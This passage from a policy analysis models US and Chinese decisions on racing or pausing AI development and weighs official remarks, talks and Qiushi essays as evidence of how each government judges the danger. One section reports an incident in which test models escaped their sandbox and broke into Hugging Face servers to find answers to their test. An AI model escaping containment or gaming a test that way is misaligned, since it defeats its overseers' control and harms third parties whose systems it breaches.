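That suggests sharing techniques as a reward for restraint. In Gan's model of a pause, both countries do the same amount of safety research for as long as they comply. Over a 36-month pause, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Applying the same proportional reduction to the example above raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 without making cheating more attractive. The countries can then sustain adequate monitoring for about 25 months instead of 19.

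Gan assumes that a country that cheats goes back to its own safety program and gets no benefit from the shared one. This assumption is the weak point, because the country could still use the techniques it had already learned. If techniques were shared gradually, a country that cheated would at least lose access to later ones.

### Matching the lever to the state

| Diagnosis | Lever to try first | Sign of failure | Next step |
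|---|---|---|---|
| A underrates the danger | Share evidence with a strength of at least 2.6 | Its experts accept the evidence, but it keeps racing | Consider whether it is B, or A holding out for payment |
| B accepts the danger | Combine evidence with compensation or a smaller prize, under inspection | It keeps raising its price or hides part of its program | Link each payment to an inspection, and consider threats only if they are credible |
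| C is confident that AI is safe | Agree now on a warning sign that would make both sides stop | It disputes that the sign has appeared, or refuses to stop | Apply the penalties agreed in advance, and challenge its confidence in its experts |
| E fears its rival | Offer mutual restraint with inspections | It keeps racing although inspectors find no violations | Ask what the inspections could miss, then consider whether it is really A or B |
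| The state could be A or B | Offer evidence and a payment of about 0.07 together | It rejects the offer | Find out whether it doubts the evidence before offering more |

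## Applying the method to the United States and China

The United States and China are both still developing AI. Because each has a rival that hasn't stopped, its choice to race doesn't show how dangerous it believes AI is or how much risk it would accept. An analyst has to use talks, speeches, articles and export rules to judge which of the earlier cases each government resembles: A or C, which see little danger; B, which accepts a large danger; or E, which races only because its rival does. Many of these sources concern other dangers, such as cyberattacks, which a government can take very seriously without expecting anyone to lose control of AI.

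### From Switzerland to Beijing

After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California in 2023, both governments sent delegations to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

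Taken at face value, the dismissal is evidence about belief, and it fits State A or State C. But Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". The dismissal is therefore also evidence of distrust, because a delegate who suspects a trap has a reason to play down the danger whatever he thinks of it. Admitting the danger would concede the case for limits.

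The delegates may also have been thinking of a different technology. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says China concentrates on applying AI in factories, robots and the rest of the economy, while American companies pursue AGI. Sullivan thinks this made loss of control seem abstract to Beijing. In the model, p is the probability of disaster if the state itself races, so someone could sincerely give a low p for factory software and have no opinion about superintelligence.

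Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that Beijing was either uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks. He thinks China fell behind because it lacked computing power. If he is right, the delegates' indifference was partly a negotiating position.

In November 2024 the two governments agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Probably neither gave up anything it wanted, so the agreement is weak evidence about either one's p or p*. It does show that they could agree on human control while disagreeing about runaway AI.

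Three American researchers, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), took up loss of control again in April 2026. *Ahead of Beijing* describes their six days of forums and private meetings in Shanghai and Beijing with researchers, officials and company representatives. They concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue. That suggests more willingness to discuss the subject than in 2024, but they don't report how likely their hosts thought the danger was. They had travelled to argue for cooperation, which gave them a reason to see progress.

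By the time Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, both governments were worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that was exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, alarmed after meeting the heads of large banks, privately advised that the government review new models before release. Private advice is better evidence of what an official believes than a speech is, because it can't be a bluff aimed at China. But this advice shows only one official's view of a cyber danger. After companies objected, the White House assured them that reviews would be voluntary.

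Bessent also said in May that talks were possible because the United States was ahead. His remark concerns America's position in the race, not its estimate of the danger. Senator Richard Blumenthal was explicit about his fear of the rival, telling Semafor that he doubted China was trustworthy and expected it to steal intellectual property. Semafor also notes that Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos. The refusal may have been prudent, but it prevented the think tank from checking the American warnings itself.

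### An AI that escaped its test

An incident in July 2026 resembled the warning signs discussed earlier. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) describes it in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. It had relaxed their safety restrictions but barred them from direct internet access. The models broke out of the isolated test environment, inferred that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers.

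The July incident was evidence about control, but it was weaker than the evidence that sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study said would raise their estimates tenfold. That evidence would be a finding that systems had copied themselves and evaded shutdown, whereas the July models were looking for the answers to a test. Neither government stopped, but State A would have carried on while its rival was still racing, even if the incident had persuaded it.

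The Chinese commentary is more informative than the lack of a pause. Zhong Yan calls loss of control a real risk and cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely. Zhong Yan also cites the opposing view of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, that people who expect AI to take over are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong Yan then blames the incident on American inattention to safety and insists that the answer is to govern AI better, not to refuse to develop it.

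A reader who accepts that explanation learns much more about American laboratories than about Chinese ones. The event can therefore raise Beijing's estimate of the danger from American AI while barely changing its estimate for its own program.

### What American leaders say about the danger

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that Trump responded the next day, saying that unnamed "negative forces" were warning about "things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins".

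The first remark is about belief and describes a government like A or C. The second is about stakes. A leader who thinks the winner takes everything values restraint less in comparison, which raises p*. Trump also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks. This resembles what Tan calls the saviour premium, the extra reason to race a state has when it trusts its own AI more than its rival's.

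Two weeks later, in ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he said more bluntly that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared the fears to climate change and other supposed hoaxes. He also rejected cooperation with China because America was ahead: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

The claimed lead makes fear of China a weaker explanation for racing. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state gains less from racing when it is already likely to win. Suppose the United States expected only a 10 percent chance of losing if both sides made the same choice. Racing against a China that had paused would then give it a competitive gain of about 0.08, compared with 0.39 for evenly matched states. If it considered catastrophe nine times as bad as a safe win was good, it would race only if it estimated the danger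 at below 0.8 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for evenly matched states. A government that is sure of its lead and would race even against a paused rival must therefore see very little danger or mind catastrophe less. However, Trump also said he worried about losing the lead, and China had not paused.

Many Americans do reason like State E. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears that America must slow down but can't unless China does, and that China won't. He complains that people who rely on this argument often admit they know little about China. The argument also differs from Trump's, because someone who believes it should welcome a verified Chinese pause, whereas someone who considers the danger a hoax would see no need to match one.

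Trump's language had changed by November. He still opposed global rules when he met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But the next day he said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes this remark and also quotes him as saying of superintelligence that "it may be too super".

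A rough calculation shows how much such remarks should change an analyst's view. Suppose the analyst first thinks it equally likely that the administration sees little danger, accepts a large danger or races only because China does. The first kind of government might have a 60 percent chance of calling the fears a hoax, the second 30 percent and the third 10 percent. After the September remarks, the analyst should then assign the three explanations probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. If the third kind of government is three times as likely as either of the others to talk of joint guardrails, such talk should change those probabilities to 50, 25 and 25 percent.

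These inputs are guesses, and they assume that the remarks reflect policy. In September Trump was resisting calls for regulation at home, and in November he was presenting the results of a summit. If he says whatever suits the occasion, the remarks are about equally likely under every explanation, and the probabilities return to one third each.

### The *Qiushi* essay and Xi's remarks

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi* published a much stronger warning than anything the delegates had said in Switzerland. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of slipping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom jacquesthibs cites,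 calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

Some evidence suggests that the concern is sincere. The warning is in a Chinese-language journal, which would be an odd place for a bluff meant to slow American laboratories. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an official English account of the summit, gave readers abroad a milder version. It reports that Xi called for coordination to address AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but it does not mention extinction. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers in Beijing had also been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers describe. These preparations are more credible evidence of concern than speeches because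 they require effort.

But the essay also serves a bargaining purpose. Qing Yuan condemns repeated rounds of unilateral export controls and says they are eroding the trust needed for joint work on military AI and risk assessment. If readers accept that AI threatens everyone and that only cooperation can help, the controls look reckless. In the week the essay appeared, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

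The essay may also be domestic messaging. It presents Xi's July speech on AI as the guide to policy and tells officials to combine development with safety, leave industry room to experiment and set red lines. According to jacquesthibs, some readers take the essay as the journal's own view and see no change in policy.

Qing Yuan does not ask anyone to slow down, and recommends that countries begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Perhaps trust has to come first, but someone who expected AI to threaten human survival within a few years would probably not start with those subjects.

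An analyst should also avoid counting the same evidence several times. Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?") repeated the survival warning on 27 November, after the summit, but it is an extract from the same essay. The July article and the November essay also share whole sentences, including the demand to keep AI under human control that Xi made in Shenzhen. These texts are closer to one official line than to separate judgements. The November essay did add its own warning of a threat to human survival, whereas in July Zhong Yan had only reported such a warning from Elon Musk.

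jacquesthibs's account of Chinese AI companies' ambitions weakens Kennedy's picture of a China interested only in applications. He reports that Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely, and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies are now "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they expect human-level AI to transform the world but think less about superintelligence.

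At least one Chinese researcher gives the same reason for racing as State E. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek, who expects AI to overtake him at his own speciality within a year. He says that if he stopped, other companies would build the same thing, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". The dangers he describes are to his career and to equality. He also distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI. His post shows how fear of rivals affects a researcher inside a laboratory, but it isn't evidence of what the Chinese government believes.

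### Why calls for coordination reveal more from the leader

Xi asks for coordination more readily than Trump does, but their positions in the race could explain the difference even if both men take the danger equally seriously.

The earlier model in which both states may race gave each an even chance of finishing first. Write q for a state's chance of finishing first, with W and D again standing for the value of winning and the cost of catastrophe:

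Value of a mutual race = (1 − p) × (2q − 1) × W − pD

Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of finishing first and the laggard 20 percent. The table shows each of the earlier states as leader and as laggard. A positive number means the state would rather both sides race than both hold back.

| State | As the laggard | As the leader |
|---|---|---|
| A (sees little danger) | −0.97W | +0.21W |
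| B (accepts a large danger) | −0.68W | +0.28W |
| E (fears its rival) | −4.28W | −3.32W |

Every laggard prefers mutual restraint, even one that thinks AI is perfectly safe, because it expects to lose the race. So if China is as far behind as Trump and Bessent claim, its support for joint limits reveals almost nothing about its p. That support also doesn't show that China would keep to the limits, since A and B would still gain by racing alone.

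The leader's choice is much more revealing. Only E would want both sides to stop, so an American offer of a verified joint pause would be strong evidence that the United States believed in the danger and was unwilling to accept it. Fairly weak evidence of danger might be enough to produce such an offer. As the leader, State A would prefer a joint pause once it put the danger above about 3.1 percent, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 would raise its estimate that far. It would still need to be sure that China had stopped too, and it would be tempted to cheat until its estimate reached 5 percent.

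Sullivan's account of how Beijing has changed has the same difficulty. He says its urgency was "considerably lower than ours" in 2023 but has risen since. New evidence could have raised Beijing's estimate of the danger, but a government that lost hope of winning would also become keener on talks. Remler says Mythos drove some Chinese technologists close to despair about catching up, and some leaders of Chinese laboratories have said they may never catch up.

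### Numbers for belief and acceptable risk

None of the official remarks above includes a probability. The only estimate in the *Qiushi* articles is Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, which Zhong Yan quotes beside a sceptic's view without endorsing a figure. Even if Beijing accepted Hinton's lower number, its decision to keep going would imply a threshold above 10 percent only if the United States had stopped and the number applied to AI developed under Beijing's proposed safeguards. A government may think that careless development is very dangerous but that its own rules remove most of the danger.

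Surveys are a limited substitute for official estimates. The median estimate of 5 to 10 percent mentioned earlier describes what AI researchers think, and a cabinet may trust some of them and ignore the rest. American opinion polls measure concern, which combines how likely people think a bad outcome is with how bad they think it would be. To compare the two countries, a survey would have to ask Chinese and American officials for their p and their p* in separate questions, under the same stated conditions.

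There is even less evidence about how much risk each government would accept. Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI wins" implies a large prize and so a higher threshold for acceptable risk, but he made it while denying the danger. He did not say that the prize was worth a 10 percent chance of ruin. Qing Yuan's red lines imply that some things are unacceptable, but they limit what AI may do and don't specify how large a chance of disaster the government would tolerate.

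### Which explanations survive

An analyst can be confident that Beijing has seriously considered the risk of losing control of AI, since the Party's own theory journal has discussed it as a possible threat to human survival. An analyst can also be confident that the American administration has no single, settled view. Bessent privately pressed for reviews of new models, and Trump went from talking about hoaxes to talking about guardrails in eight weeks.

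| Explanation | United States | China | Observation that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees little danger (A or C) | Best fit for Trump's September remarks, though they may be domestic messaging | Fits the talks in Switzerland, but fits the *Qiushi* essay only if that is bargaining or messaging | An internal estimate, or a change of course after stronger evidence |
| Accepts a large danger (B) | Open, with little direct support | Open, since the essay combines a survival warning with continued development | An internal document that admits a large danger and recommends racing even if the rival stops |
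| Races because the rival does (E) | Common in the American debate, but a poor fit for Trump's own reasons | Open, though any laggard would also ask for coordination | The response to a credible offer of a verified joint pause |

For the United States, the best working diagnosis is that the president has a low probability estimate, though this does not apply to all his advisers. China is harder to diagnose. Given the essay, a negligible estimate seems less likely than it did in 2024, but there is not enough evidence to choose confidently between B and E.

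### What the dialogue can carry

The two governments set up a channel on AI during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical announcements, in which they promise a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a separate line for reporting incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI. Beijing seemed pleased with the arrangement and described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

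The United States limited its superintelligence dialogue with China from the start. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supports diplomacy but insists that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His position could reflect a low estimate of the danger or distrust of China and international bodies. Either way, it leaves little room for binding limits or inspections.

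Before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also described the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. The announced results were more modest. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Bessent stressed that this had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

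Xinhua's account of the meeting does not include the military agreement, but it mentions an intention to draw up an "action plan" for relations in general. Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, judges that Trump had little to show beyond a joint statement on some issues. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The dialogue is best suited to sharing evidence, which, of the levers described earlier, is the right one to try first on a government that underrates the danger. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends starting with how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise "red teams" that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Sharing methods also partly avoids the problem of distrust, because each government can test its own models instead of relying on its rival's warning, although a flaw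 in a shared method would mislead both.

The dialogue can do much less for a government like E, which needs to know that its rival has stopped, because an incident line carries only what the sender chooses to report. Compensation would have to come from outside the dialogue, and Washington is moving away from concessions on chips. Bessent says that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, is the most advanced that China can buy, and that Chinese companies are ordering few of them. Tariff cuts are on a separate agenda, and the leaders announced none in November.

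The alert line could become the first half of a contingent agreement, but the governments would have to decide what to report. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The governments could start with incidents like the one in July, when an AI system left its developer's test environment and entered someone else's network. Kelly, one of the researchers who visited China in April, helped present a method for spotting early signs of lost control, and that method could supply other examples.

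Negotiating that list would also test the diagnoses, because a government that truly regards loss of control as a hoax should readily agree to report such incidents. If it refused, it might fear exposing its laboratories' secrets or think the incidents more likely than it admits. Agreement to report would still be weak evidence of a willingness to stop. Stronger evidence would require both sides to promise to pause after a sufficiently serious incident, which Kratsios's limits make unlikely for now.
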